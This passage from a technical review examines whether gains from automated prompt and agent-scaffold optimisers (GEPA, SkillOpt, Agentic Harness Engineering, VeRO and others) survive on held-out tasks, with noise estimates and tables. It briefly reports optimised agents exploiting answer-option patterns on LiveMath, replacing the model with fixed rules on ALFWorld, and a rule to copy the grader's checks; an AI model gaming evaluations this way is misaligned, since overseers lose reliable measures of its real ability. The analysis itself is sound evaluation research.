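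A small development set may therefore be enough to find a better prompt, provided that candidates are easy to generate and good ones are fairly common. But an engineer can't rely on the chosen prompt's score on that set to decide whether it is worth deploying.

### Comparing a gain with a search in which nothing helps

Without a held-out set, one can judge a development gain by estimating how large a gain the same search would have found among useless candidates. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) did this for two optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt, in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. SkillOpt edits a document of written advice for the model and keeps an edit only if the development score rises. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on a laptop and used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, and MATH-500, which contains competition maths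 problems.

For each run, they subtracted the starting prompt's score from the winning prompt's score on every development task, then centred these differences so that their average was zero. From the centred differences, they drew as many simulated candidates as the optimiser had tried, flipping signs at random, and kept the best one. Repeating this 20,000 times gave a distribution of gains for a search in which no candidate is really better than the starting prompt.

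| Run | Tasks | Candidates | Development gain | Median gain if nothing helps | 95th percentile | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

SkillOpt and GEPA both gained 6.0 points on the development tasks in their MATH-500 runs, although GEPA's score also gave credit for correct formatting. SkillOpt tried 20 candidates on 50 tasks, and its gain was about what luck alone would produce. GEPA tried three candidates on 100 tasks, and its gain was above the 95th percentile of what luck would produce. Only GEPA's gain carried over to the held-out problems.

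The expected-maximum formula for useless candidates gives nearly the same medians. The differences in SkillOpt's MATH-500 run had a standard deviation of 24.0 points, so the best of 20 useless candidates should show a gain of about $24.0/\sqrt{50} \times 1.87 \approx 6.3$ points. For GEPA, the same calculation gives $23.1/\sqrt{100} \times 0.85 \approx 2.0$ points. The check uses only scores the optimiser has already produced, so an engineer can do it in a minute.

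The comparison is only a rough check because the simulated candidates are independent, whereas real ones resemble each other and build on earlier results. Giummarra and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic, not as an acceptance rule. Four runs are also too few to tell how often it is right.

A later run with a different model suggests that a large development gain doesn't guarantee a held-out improvement either. With Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, SkillOpt's development score rose by 15.6 points, but its held-out score fell by 3.2. Giummarra and colleagues did not simulate a distribution for this run, but the gain is well above DeepSeek's 95th percentile of 9.1 points, so something other than luck in the choice of tasks may have been involved. SkillOpt's starting version scored 62.0 on the development tasks, while the plain starting prompt scored 82.2 on the held-out ones. Sampling error on 100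 tasks is far too small to explain a 20-point gap. SkillOpt may have started with a handicap that existed only in its own test set-up, and much of its apparent gain may have come from removing it.

Even a gain that carries over to held-out problems may not reflect better reasoning. When Giummarra and colleagues examined DeepSeek's answers to the 250 held-out MATH-500 problems, they found that GEPA's prompt had turned 18 from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously used up its token limit without giving a final answer. In the other six, it had given a correct answer in a format that the scoring program didn't accept. They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. The gain is still useful, particularly as answers also arrived 30% faster.

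### False gains with larger development sets

False gains can occur even with a few hundred development examples. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) used 300 to optimise prompts for SST-5, a task that rates the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. Averaged over three runs, accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.9% on those examples, but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on a separate test set. Acharya and colleagues attribute this 5.8-point difference in gains to selection on noise. The final prompt scored 3.6 points higher on the development examples than on the test set, and the starting prompt scored 2.2 points lower, which together account for the difference.

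As with GEPA, the false gain does not affect the main published results, which are test scores. It appeared in a side experiment on one of the optimiser's settings. Acharya and colleagues note that the runs in this experiment were among the few repeated runs for which they had both scores.

They also worked out what a mathematical guarantee would look like. If a researcher fixes $M$ prompts in advance and scores each on $n$ examples, then with 95% probability none of the scores is wrong by more than

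$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40M)}{2n}}.$$

With 500 examples, this margin is 6.1 points for a single prompt and 10.3 points for 1,001 prompts, the most that one of their longer runs could evaluate. Both figures assume the prompts were fixed in advance. A search chooses its prompts as it runs, so a valid guarantee has to cover every prompt it could have reached, which widens the margin to more than 24 points. That is too wide to be useful in practice, which is why measurements on held-out data matter so much here.

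*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found a milder overstatement. Across 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the development examples and 5.2 on the test examples, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the two gains were almost equal, at 2.9 and 2.6 points, while on the other benchmarks they were 15.0 and 8.9. Of the 12 runs that improved on the development examples, nine also improved on the test examples, and three each answered one fewer test question correctly.

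### From short answers to agents

Nearly all of these measurements come from tasks with one model call and fixed rules for marking the answer. Hu and Tang tested models of up to 27 billion parameters, and did not test agents or code. With an agent, variation between rollouts adds to the noise, and development sets are often smaller. Even a set of sixteen questions is much larger than the three games on which the Balatro optimiser judged each candidate.

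One experiment with an agent does include both measurements. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA to rewrite the two main prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The agent ran on GPT-5.4 and used about 146,000 tokens per request before optimisation, which is at the low end for agent rollouts. Its reward ranged from 0 to 1. A wrong answer scored zero, and otherwise the score depended on the quality of the citations, which other language models judged. GEPA had 24 tasks for feedback, another 24 as its development set and a budget of 240 rollouts. The held-out set had 500 tasks on different topics.

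In the first run, GEPA produced six new versions. The best raised the development score by 0.202 and the held-out score by 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The improvement was real, but the development score overstated it by a factor of about 2.6.

Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for the higher development score, although almost half of the winning text consisted of answers copied from the feedback tasks. The development tasks covered different topics, so the copied answers could hardly have raised the score there. They didn't help on the 24 feedback tasks either, where the new prompts gained only 0.090, about the same as on tasks the optimiser had never seen.

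Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap came from choosing among noisy scores on a small set of tasks, and the numbers are consistent with this. The held-out results imply that the difference between the two versions varied across tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.32. On 24 tasks, the best of six versions with no real improvement would then show a gain of about $0.32/\sqrt{24} \times 1.27 \approx 0.08$, which is most of the 0.12 overstatement.

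More detailed feedback helped more than more careful scoring. In a separate comparison with two runs per condition, GEPA had an average held-out gain of 0.075 when it received its normal feedback, which comments on each part of the reward, such as whether the links worked and whether the sources supported the claims. When GEPA received only the total score, the development score still rose by 0.040, but held-out performance fell by 0.021. Scoring every rollout three times and averaging the judges' verdicts gave a held-out gain of 0.059, no better than scoring once. This is not very surprising, because repeated judging does not reduce the variation between tasks or between rollouts.

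Two further runs of the main experiment had development gains of 0.290 and 0.147, and held-out gains of 0.130 and 0.112. The held-out gain was statistically significant in all three runs, but it was only 39% of the development gain in the first run, and 45% and 76% in the other two. The run with the smallest development gain had the second-largest held-out gain, so an engineer ranking the three final prompts by development score would have put the second- and third-best in the wrong order.

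## Whether gains from optimised agent scaffolds hold up

GEPA's gains with the research agent shrank on new tasks but did not disappear. Optimisers that can rewrite the whole scaffold, not just its prompts, have had more mixed results. Some have more than doubled an agent's held-out score, while others have produced no gain.

### Luck, fitting and extra attempts

If an optimiser raises the booking agent's development score by ten points, the gain may come from lucky rollouts, which a rerun on the same requests would reveal. It may also come from an edit that suits only those requests, like the direct-flight rule, which only a test on new requests would reveal. Such a test also uses new rollouts, so it removes both kinds of error but doesn't show which one caused the gain.

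The score may also rise because the agent got more tries. A search might attempt every request five times, and if a request counts as solved when any attempt worked, the score will rise even if every edit was useless. An edit can also build extra tries into the scaffold, for example by making the agent start again after a failed payment. That gain would carry over to new requests, so an engineer needs a matched-budget comparison to detect it, which gives the original scaffold the same number of attempts or the same amount of compute.

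### No held-out gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested scaffold optimisation on new tasks and under matched budgets. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and three models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The starting scaffold gave the model a single command-line tool. They optimised it with Agentic Harness Engineering, a published method that edits prompts, tools, memory and control code, but switched off its search for existing scaffolds elsewhere. In each of five rounds, the agent tried every task once with the current scaffold. The same model attempted the tasks and proposed the scaffold edits, so GPT-5.4 mini had to rewrite its own scaffold.

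The competing methods also got five attempts per task. Parallel sampling runs the starting scaffold five times independently. Sequential refinement uses the same scaffold but shows the agent a summary of its previous attempt. Per-task adaptation rewrites the scaffold after each attempt, for that task only. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models, with two runs of each, when every method could use the tasks' unit tests (programs that check the result).

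| Method | Reported single-attempt score | Solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold, one attempt | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Scaffold evolution | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task adaptation | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Evolution raised the single-attempt score from 67.6 to 69.7. Parallel sampling reached 82.0, but it uses the tests to pick a successful attempt out of five, so evolution's 79.0 is a fairer comparison. The three-point gap comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini, with which evolution solved 64.6% of tasks and parallel sampling 74.1%. With GPT-5.4, evolution was 2.2 points ahead.

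Even on the fairer comparison, five tries with a steadily revised scaffold did no better than five tries with the original. The 2.1-point gain in the single-attempt score is also within the noise, since the starting scaffold with GPT-5.4 mini averaged 59.4 over two runs in one experiment and 56.9 over two runs in another.

Without the unit tests, the agent had to judge its own attempts. In this setting, parallel sampling raised the average from 68.2 to 72.3, while evolution lowered it to 67.4. Evolution lowered GPT-5.4's score the most, from 75.3 to 69.7.

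A better scaffold could still be useful, because parallel sampling needs five attempts at every new task and a way to recognise the successful one. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the evolved scaffolds worked on new tasks. They used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose the best scaffold and 34 for the final test. The score rose by 1.2 points with Opus 4.6, stayed the same with GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini, for an average gain of 0.0. Doubling the number of rounds for Opus 4.6 turned its gain into a loss of 0.3 points.

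They conclude that the method overfits severely to its search tasks. The evidence for this is thin, because the single-attempt gain was only about two points even when the search and the test used the same tasks. The held-out test is also small. If these rollouts vary as much as WebArena's, the average gain has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the test could have missed a true gain of five. The scaffold was also chosen on only 10 tasks, each worth ten points, which made a poor choice more likely. The results are better evidence that this optimiser did little for these agents than that it overfitted.

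### Rewriting the scaffold during a long game

The same researchers found much larger gains in ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. Each game has several levels, and the score for a completed level depends on how many actions the agent took compared with a human:

$$\min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^{2}\right).$$

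An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. Each run allowed up to 2,000 actions.

The starting scaffold was VISTA, a strong scaffold for visual games, with its memory turned off. On the 25 public games it averaged 43.3 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.1 with GPT-5.6 Terra. When the agent could write and revise notes as it played, the averages rose to 59.3 and 25.9. When it could also write its own tools and reusable instructions, the averages rose to 77.5 and 38.2.

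Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs for these games, but a rough check using the spread of results across games suggests that luck in individual games is unlikely to explain the gains. With Opus 4.8, the full version beat the fixed scaffold in 19 games and lost in four, and the average gain was nearly five times its standard error. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it won 18 and lost six, and the average gain was more than three times its standard error.

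Extra moves can't explain the gains either, because both versions had the same action budget. Extra computation might explain part of them, because Opus 4.8 ran its own tools about 132 times per game, and a tool could search through possible moves without using any actions. The experiment didn't test whether tools written for one game help in another, since the aim was to do well on each game separately.

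Unlike the usual optimisation loop, this process let the agent edit its scaffold whenever it chose, with no acceptance rule comparing noisy scores. The agent could also see quickly whether an edit worked. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match symbols that might be rotated or reflected. With notes alone, it misread the symbols and used 1,320 actions trying combinations on the second level. With tools, it wrote code to read the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions. An optimiser that gets only a pass or fail at the end of a long rollout cannot check an edit this directly.

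The room left for improvement probably matters too. An edit that takes an agent from level one to level six is easy to distinguish from noise. On Terminal-Bench, the same hard tasks stayed unsolved through every round, and many per-task edits recorded facts the agent could have found for itself. For example, on a task that involved counting the tokens in a dataset, the proposer wrote facts about the dataset's columns into the prompt. Wang and colleagues did not vary feedback and room for improvement separately, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

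The EdgeBench results are less convincing. In five games, including NetHack and a theme-park simulator, the agent had 12 hours to write and improve a program that plays the game. Regular scaffold updates raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. But the fixed scaffold scored higher in three of the ten comparisons, and most of the gain came from just three of the others.

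Each EdgeBench result is also the average of the highest scores from only two 12-hour runs. Taking the highest score inflates both methods' results (the winner's curse) and favours whichever method makes more submissions or has more variable scores.

### Larger gains from basic starting scaffolds

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, built a benchmark in which the optimiser never sees the held-out tasks. Five frontier models acted as the optimiser, each through two different coding agents, and the study scored 111 runs in total. The optimiser could read full traces for 20% of the tasks and saw only an average score for another 40%. The remaining 40% formed the held-out set, on which the submitted scaffold ran three times per task. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the optimiser achieved,

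$$g = \frac{J(H^{+}) - J(H_0)}{1 - J(H_0)},$$

where $H_0$ is the starting scaffold and $H^{+}$ the submitted one.

The table covers the three kinds of task that began with a working scaffold: questions about government documents (OfficeQA), research in a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench). The "best optimised" column shows the highest value of $g$ converted back into a success rate.

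| Task | Range of $g$ over ten optimisers | Starting scaffold | Best optimised | Best ready-made scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 0.07 to 0.63 | 34.1% | 75.6% | 73.4% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | −0.03 to 0.48 | 46.2% | 72.0% | 70.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.01 to 0.29 | 24.1% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

Many of these gains are clearly real. The benchmark measures noise as the median difference between two scorings of the same scaffold. This standard is lenient because half of all comparisons between identical scaffolds would exceed it. However, 14 of the 30 average gains are at least three times that difference, or roughly two standard deviations, and nine of those 14 are on OfficeQA. The development scores were still too high. In most runs, the submitted scaffold scored lower on the held-out tasks than the best score seen during the search, although the held-out tasks may also have been harder.

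However, the starting scaffolds were deliberately basic. The best optimiser brought them about level with the best ready-made scaffold on two tasks but left them far behind on Terminal-Bench, where ready-made scaffolds scored from 33.3% to 60.7% with the same model, xAI's grok-build. That wide range counts against one suggestion by Wang and colleagues, that Terminal-Bench may not be very sensitive to scaffold design.

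Tsui and colleagues also started with simple agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, and let coding agents edit everything except the model. This table gives average accuracy on held-out tasks across all coding agents and budgets when the optimiser had no special instructions.

| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | Starting agent | Optimised agent | Best published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 280 | 0.277 | 0.694 | 0.475 |
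| OfficeQA | 172 | 0.322 | 0.539 | 0.488 |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 0.578 | 0.998 | 0.858 |
| SearchQA | 1,400 | 0.764 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| LiveMath | 125 | 0.261 | 0.649 | 0.328 |

Differences between the coding agents mostly fell within the variation between runs, but the gains over the starting agents were far too large to be explained by that variation. The lead over published methods is harder to interpret because Tsui and colleagues took the published scores as reported, from experiments with different starting scores, such as 0.731 on ALFWorld. Another difficulty is that the best published method, SkillOpt, edits only a document of advice.

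Some of these gains hold up on new tasks even though the model is no better at the work. On ALFWorld, almost every run without special instructions replaced the model with fixed rules. On LiveMath, most runs answered some of the multiple-choice questions from patterns in the answer options alone. The held-out questions had the same patterns, so testing on them couldn't expose the shortcut. Extra attempts may account for some of the other gains. Most SpreadsheetBench runs added a retry after a failed execution, and the optimised agents cost more to run than the starting agents on SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA and SearchQA. The study didn't compare the agents at matched budgets.

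*HarnessFlow* (2026), a newer optimiser, raised test scores by 21.7 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and by 17.9 points on τ²-bench. It also beat Meta-Harness by 7.2 points on τ²-bench when both tried 15 candidates. Its agents cost about $0.10 per task. Hand-designed scaffolds cost two to three times as much and scored lower, so higher spending per task can't explain HarnessFlow's lead over them.

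### The same optimiser with different results

An optimiser that finds a real gain in one run may not find it again. In their VeRO experiments, Ursekar and colleagues optimised two agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. Pawn had four tools and a 25-line prompt, while Knight had six tools and a 140-line prompt. The optimiser ran four times under each of four sets of instructions. The resulting agents answered 890 questions from a separate benchmark, FACTS.

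Pawn scored 54.7% on FACTS before optimisation. Of its 16 optimised versions, eight scored higher and eight scored lower. The results depended heavily on the optimiser's instructions. When the optimiser was given a library of design patterns and detailed advice on reasoning, its four runs averaged 57.9% but ranged from 49.3% to 65.2%. When it was told to make small changes one at a time, its runs averaged 53.3%, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points. Sampling error on 890 questions is at most 1.7 points, so most of the wider range is optimiser noise. A single run of the first set-up could therefore have shown a gain of about ten points or a loss of about five.

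The run that scored 49.3% had added a multi-step verification tool. It raised Pawn's GAIA score by 5.7 points but lowered its score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by 17.8 points.

Knight's results look more reliable. All 15 versions that completed the FACTS test beat the starting score of 64.7%, by 2.7 points on average. However, all 15 are compared with a single run of the starting agent, in which 60 questions ended in errors. If some of those errors happened by chance, every gain is too large by the same amount.

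VeRO's three runs on TerminalBench-2 used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. The best run raised the number of solved tasks from 27 to 33, gaining 12 and losing six. If each changed task were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a result at least that good would occur about 12% of the time. Two of the runs fixed a bug that had crashed the agent on 11 tasks, but the agent then solved only three of those tasks in one run and one in the other. The rest failed in some other way.

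### A gain confirmed with 30 rollouts per task

AT-AT, by Ravichandran and colleagues, gives the most careful measurement of a single edited toolset. The proposer read old traces and edited an agent's tools once. It did not choose among scored candidates, so picking the highest scorer could not have inflated the result. The only significant gain was on telecom requests, where the success rate rose from 29.5% to 36.8% (p = 0.003). The 95% confidence interval for the airline gain ran from −1.2 to 17.5 points. The retail score fell by 2.3 points, which was not significant.

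The traces show how the telecom tools helped. Some customers had three phone lines, and the original tools didn't show which line matched the caller's number. The proposer added a tool that looks up the line directly. On one task, a comparison version in which only the tools' descriptions could be edited checked the wrong line and stopped there in 7 of 30 rollouts. The version with the new tool found the right line in all five rollouts examined. The cost per conversation stayed at about $0.10, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement.

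The telecom gain also appeared with two other models as the proposer, at 18.1 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.9 with Kimi K3, although those agents cost more than twice as much to run. But when Ravichandran and colleagues repeated the process with five different models as the customer-service agent, the average score fell slightly, from 41.4% to 40.7%.

On the retail tasks, GEPA returned the original tools unchanged, which created an accidental control. The success rate was 0.9 points lower than in the baseline run, well within chance, but each conversation cost 13% more (p = 0.00001). Something other than the tools must have changed between the two sets of runs, possibly how often the provider could reuse stored computation. Even with 30 rollouts per task, a significance test can't separate such a change from the effect of an edit.

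### Conditions for a gain that lasts

Gains from optimised scaffolds have held up most often when the scaffold could fix the cause of the agent's failures. Ravichandran and colleagues had a language model classify a sample of failed rollouts. It estimated that better tools could address failures in 8.9% of telecom rollouts but only 3.1% of retail rollouts, where the agent usually had the information it needed but reasoned badly.

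VeRO's main experiments show the same pattern. Its best optimiser raised success on τ-bench retail requests, an earlier version of those tasks, from 38% to 55%, but gains on science and maths questions were close to zero. Raising the budget from 2 to 32 evaluations did not change the science and maths results. In one maths run, the score on 60 validation problems rose from 0.78 to 0.92, but the test score did not rise similarly. VeRO's GAIA gains are less certain because Ursekar and colleagues used the same 87 questions to choose the best version and to report its score.

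The proposer also has to be good enough to find the fault. In HarnessOpt-Bench, changing the optimiser's model altered $g$ by 0.142 on average, compared with 0.079 for changing the coding agent around it. On OfficeQA, $g$ rose from 0.03 to 0.49 over five successive GPT releases. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) found that more evaluations or more rounds help only if the proposer can suggest good candidates. This may partly explain the weak results in Wang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5.4 mini, which had to act as its own proposer.

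A gain that holds on new tasks may not hold with a different model. One VeRO run optimised a retail agent that used GPT-4.1 mini. The new scaffold raised success from 55% to 79% with the larger GPT-4.1 and from 59% to 81% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A GAIA scaffold from the same optimiser raised GPT-4.1's score by 7 points but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 6.

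## How the optimiser explains a score, and how to check the explanation

An optimiser can keep a good scaffold and still be wrong about what made it good. Scores show only that one version did better than another. To explain the difference, the proposer reads the code and traces and writes down a likely cause. The usual loop never tests that explanation, but the proposer relies on it when writing the next edit.

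### How a false explanation spreads

A lucky score can turn into a false rule in four steps:

1. The proposer finds a high score in the history beside a code change, such as a new line telling the booking agent to repeat the date.
2. It writes an explanation, perhaps that the line prevents bookings in the wrong month.
3. The optimiser stores the explanation with the score, often without any measure of how noisy the score was.
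4. In later rounds, the proposer treats the explanation as known and builds on it, for example by adding a second date check.

Later edits can then seem to confirm the mistake. If the optimiser tests three useless follow-up edits against a freshly scored incumbent, at least one will beat it by luck 75% of the time. Agents that write lessons into memory after each task can build up errors in the same way.

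Lee and colleagues print the proposer's notes from their TerminalBench-2 run, in which the proposer attributed two low scores to a rewritten prompt. By the seventh round, it attributed all six earlier failures to changes in the prompt, in how the agent finishes a task, or in how the agent processes the terminal's output. One of these failures had scored 63.3% against the starting scaffold's 64.4%, a gap of about one success in 90. The proposer then left those parts unchanged and gave the agent a summary of the available files and software at the start of each task. This produced the best score of the run, but it doesn't confirm the explanation, because the summary could have improved the score regardless of what caused the earlier low scores.

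In the tenth round, the proposer took a lesson from a separate search, whose records linked an 18-point gain to an instruction not to clean up service files. The only candidate in the current run that had tried this idea crashed before getting a score.

Reading the whole trace doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 499 episodes in which a coding agent searched for the right file. Judges that saw the full trace showed collider bias, a distortion that can arise when a judge assesses a step in light of later events the step helped cause. The study suggests that such judgements often measure how relevant a step looks rather than how much it contributed.

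Some explanations have little basis in the traces. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, had Claude Code work on 30 software bugs, review each session and propose changes to its own scaffold. Of its 125 proposals, 101 were based on something in the session. But 18 of the 43 proposals about lint (automatic code-style checks) recommended a check regardless of what had happened. The review instructions probably encouraged this, because they told the agent to report missing checks as a problem.

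Hao and colleagues try to filter out explanations that fit only one task. Their optimiser stores a justification with each proposed edit, then merges the proposals from a batch of tasks and keeps what looks general. This should remove some of these explanations, but it can't remove a plausible misreading that recurs across several tasks.

### Several changes in one candidate

A candidate often contains more than one change. Suppose the proposer gives the booking agent a date check, which helps, and also makes it delete old messages sooner, which does harm. The true success rates might be:

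| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 50% |
| Date check only | 56% |
| Earlier deletion only | 46% |
| Both changes | 52% |

The optimiser tests only the first and last versions. Even with no noise in the scores, it would measure a gain of 2 points, keep both changes and record both as improvements. If earlier deletion lowered the score by 8 points instead of 4, the optimiser would reject the whole candidate, including the date check. More rollouts of the combined version would not separate the two effects.

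Treude and Baltes found a real case in a two-line instruction file for SymPy, a mathematics library. The first line named the correct program for running tests. Without the file, the agent began all five sessions by trying a program that wasn't installed, and with the file it began none that way. The second line was an instruction to run lint checks before finishing. The agent followed it in every session, and the median time rose from 88 to 156 seconds.

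Two changes can also depend on each other. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of old and new models with old and new scaffolds, and the same method works for two edits. Let $j_{ab}$ be the expected score, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the first and second changes are present and 0 if not. The interaction is

$$j_{11} - j_{10} - j_{01} + j_{00}.$$

In the booking example it is $52 - 56 - 46 + 50 = 0$, so the effects add up. A positive value means the combined effect of the changes is greater than the sum of their separate effects, though the combination may still be worse than making no change.

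### Agentic Harness Engineering

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, designed an optimiser to make each edit's effect easier to trace. It is the method that Wang and colleagues later tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each round works like this:

1. The agent attempts every task twice with the current scaffold.
2. A second agent reads the traces and writes a report on each task, plus an overview of the whole benchmark. The proposer starts with the overview and can open the reports or the raw traces when it needs more detail.
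3. The proposer edits the scaffold, which keeps its prompt, tools, memory and other components in separate files. It saves each edit separately, so the optimiser can undo one without losing the rest.
4. For each edit, the proposer records the evidence of failure, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
5. After the next round, the optimiser compares these predictions with the tasks that changed, and can undo edits that didn't work.

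The proposer cannot change the grader or the model's settings, which rules out two easy ways to raise the score.

Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, with GPT-5.4 in every role. The score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, but 77.0% is probably too high because it is the best score from the search, on the same tasks. If these rollouts vary as much as WebArena's, a search of this size would show a gain of about 3 points even if nothing helped. The final scaffold also raised scores on these tasks by 2.3 to 10.1 points in five tests with other models or reasoning settings, which lucky rollouts in the original search can't explain. On the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score only from 75.2% to 75.6%, though it used 12% fewer tokens.

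#### How accurate the predictions were

The table compares the proposer's predictions with random guesses. Precision is the share of predicted changes that happened, and recall is the share of actual changes that the proposer predicted.

| Prediction | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the edit will fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
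| Tasks the edit will break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The proposer was poor at predicting harm. Over nine rounds it named 43 tasks that might get worse, and five of them did. Another 40 tasks that it had not named also got worse.

Its predictions of fixes look much better, at about five times the accuracy of random guessing, partly because that baseline is too low. The random guesses cover all 89 tasks, including those that the agent already passes every time, which no edit can fix. About a quarter of rollouts failed during the search, so at most about 45 tasks had a failure in a typical round, and about six tasks improved. Guesses limited to tasks with a recent failure would therefore have been right at least 13% of the time, and perhaps 26%. The same problem affects the baseline for predicted harm much less, because most tasks were passing and could get worse.

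A prediction can also come true by chance. Suppose an edit has no effect on a task that the agent passes half of the time. With two rollouts per round, the agent's score on that task will rise in the next round 31% of the time and fall 31% of the time. If the proposer listed only tasks like this, nearly a third of its predicted fixes would come true even though the edit had no effect.

An example from Lin and colleagues shows how hard it is to assign credit. On a task about recovering a damaged database, the agent passed one of two rollouts with the starting scaffold and both after the first edits. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each rollout would pass both one time in four, but this agent also passed both in every later round, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Lin and colleagues credit eight new rules in the system prompt, including one to copy the grader's checks before finishing.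 But the proposer also changed the shell tool's time limit in that round, and this task was not among the 14 that it expected the rules to fix.

#### Testing the components separately

Lin and colleagues also added each evolved component separately to the starting scaffold. Middleware here means code that runs between the agent's steps, for example to issue warnings.

| Scaffold | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
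|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| With new memory only | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| With new tools only | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| With new middleware only | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| With new system prompt only | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| With all new components | 77.0% | 53.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the memory, tools and middleware, not from the prompt. The three separate gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full scaffold gained only 7.3. They think the components overlap, because the memory, the middleware and the prompt all make the agent recheck its work.

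This is plausible, but the measurements are too noisy to establish it. The percentages for the single-component versions match whole numbers of tasks, which suggests one rollout per task. With WebArena's level of variation, each version's difference from the starting scaffold would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so even the gain of 5.6 points from memory could be chance. The gap between 11.1 and 7.3 would have a standard error of about 7 points.

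### How much evidence to show the proposer

The proposer's explanation also depends on how much of each rollout it reads and how many rollouts it compares. A short extract may leave out the mistake that caused a failure, while a long trace contains many events unrelated to it. If the proposer reads only one failed rollout, it may write a fix that applies only to that task. Comparing several can reveal a shared cause, but takes up more of the proposer's context.

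Nie and colleagues found no setting that worked best everywhere. In their Atari experiments, stretches of play lasting 25 to 400 steps worked better than single steps in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, but worse in Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest. They suggest that Space Invaders benefits from longer stretches because the player has to coordinate shooting and movement, and the consequences come later.

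To study batching, they optimised a prompt and the code that extracts the model's answer on eight tasks from BigBench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions. Before each of 15 updates, the proposer saw one, three or five attempted questions with feedback. On held-out questions, one attempt worked best on three tasks, three attempts on another three, and five attempts on two. On the task about causes, accuracy rose from 37.5% with one attempt to 53.1% with five. When they repeated this task with an optimiser from DSPy, accuracy instead fell from 47.2% to 27.8%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

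The starting code also affects what the proposer can find. On two machine-learning tasks from MLAgentBench, Nie and colleagues gave the optimiser either one large function to edit or several smaller ones. In predicting house prices, the single-function programs beat 64.1% of competition entries on average, against 43.8% for programs built from smaller functions. On Spaceship Titanic, a task about predicting which passengers disappeared, the averages over five runs were almost identical. The best program built from smaller functions beat 86.6% of entries and the best single-function program beat 72.7%, but their accuracies were close, at 80.43% and 80.00%.

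Nie and colleagues then varied all three choices while optimising a scaffold for command-line tasks. The 18 combinations scored between 33.3% and 80.0% on TBLite, another benchmark of such tasks, and they take this range as evidence that the choices matter. But each score comes from one run on each of 15 tasks. The scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points, while the share of heads in 15 coin flips has one of about 13, so chance could account for much of the spread. The combination that scored 80.0% solved only 4 of 15 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0.

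Their most practical result is a rule for dividing a fixed context budget. Suppose the scaffold's code takes up $h$ tokens, the description of a task takes $d$, and each step of a trace takes $u$. Showing the proposer $n$ tasks with up to $L$ steps of each then uses about

$$h + n\,(d + uL)$$

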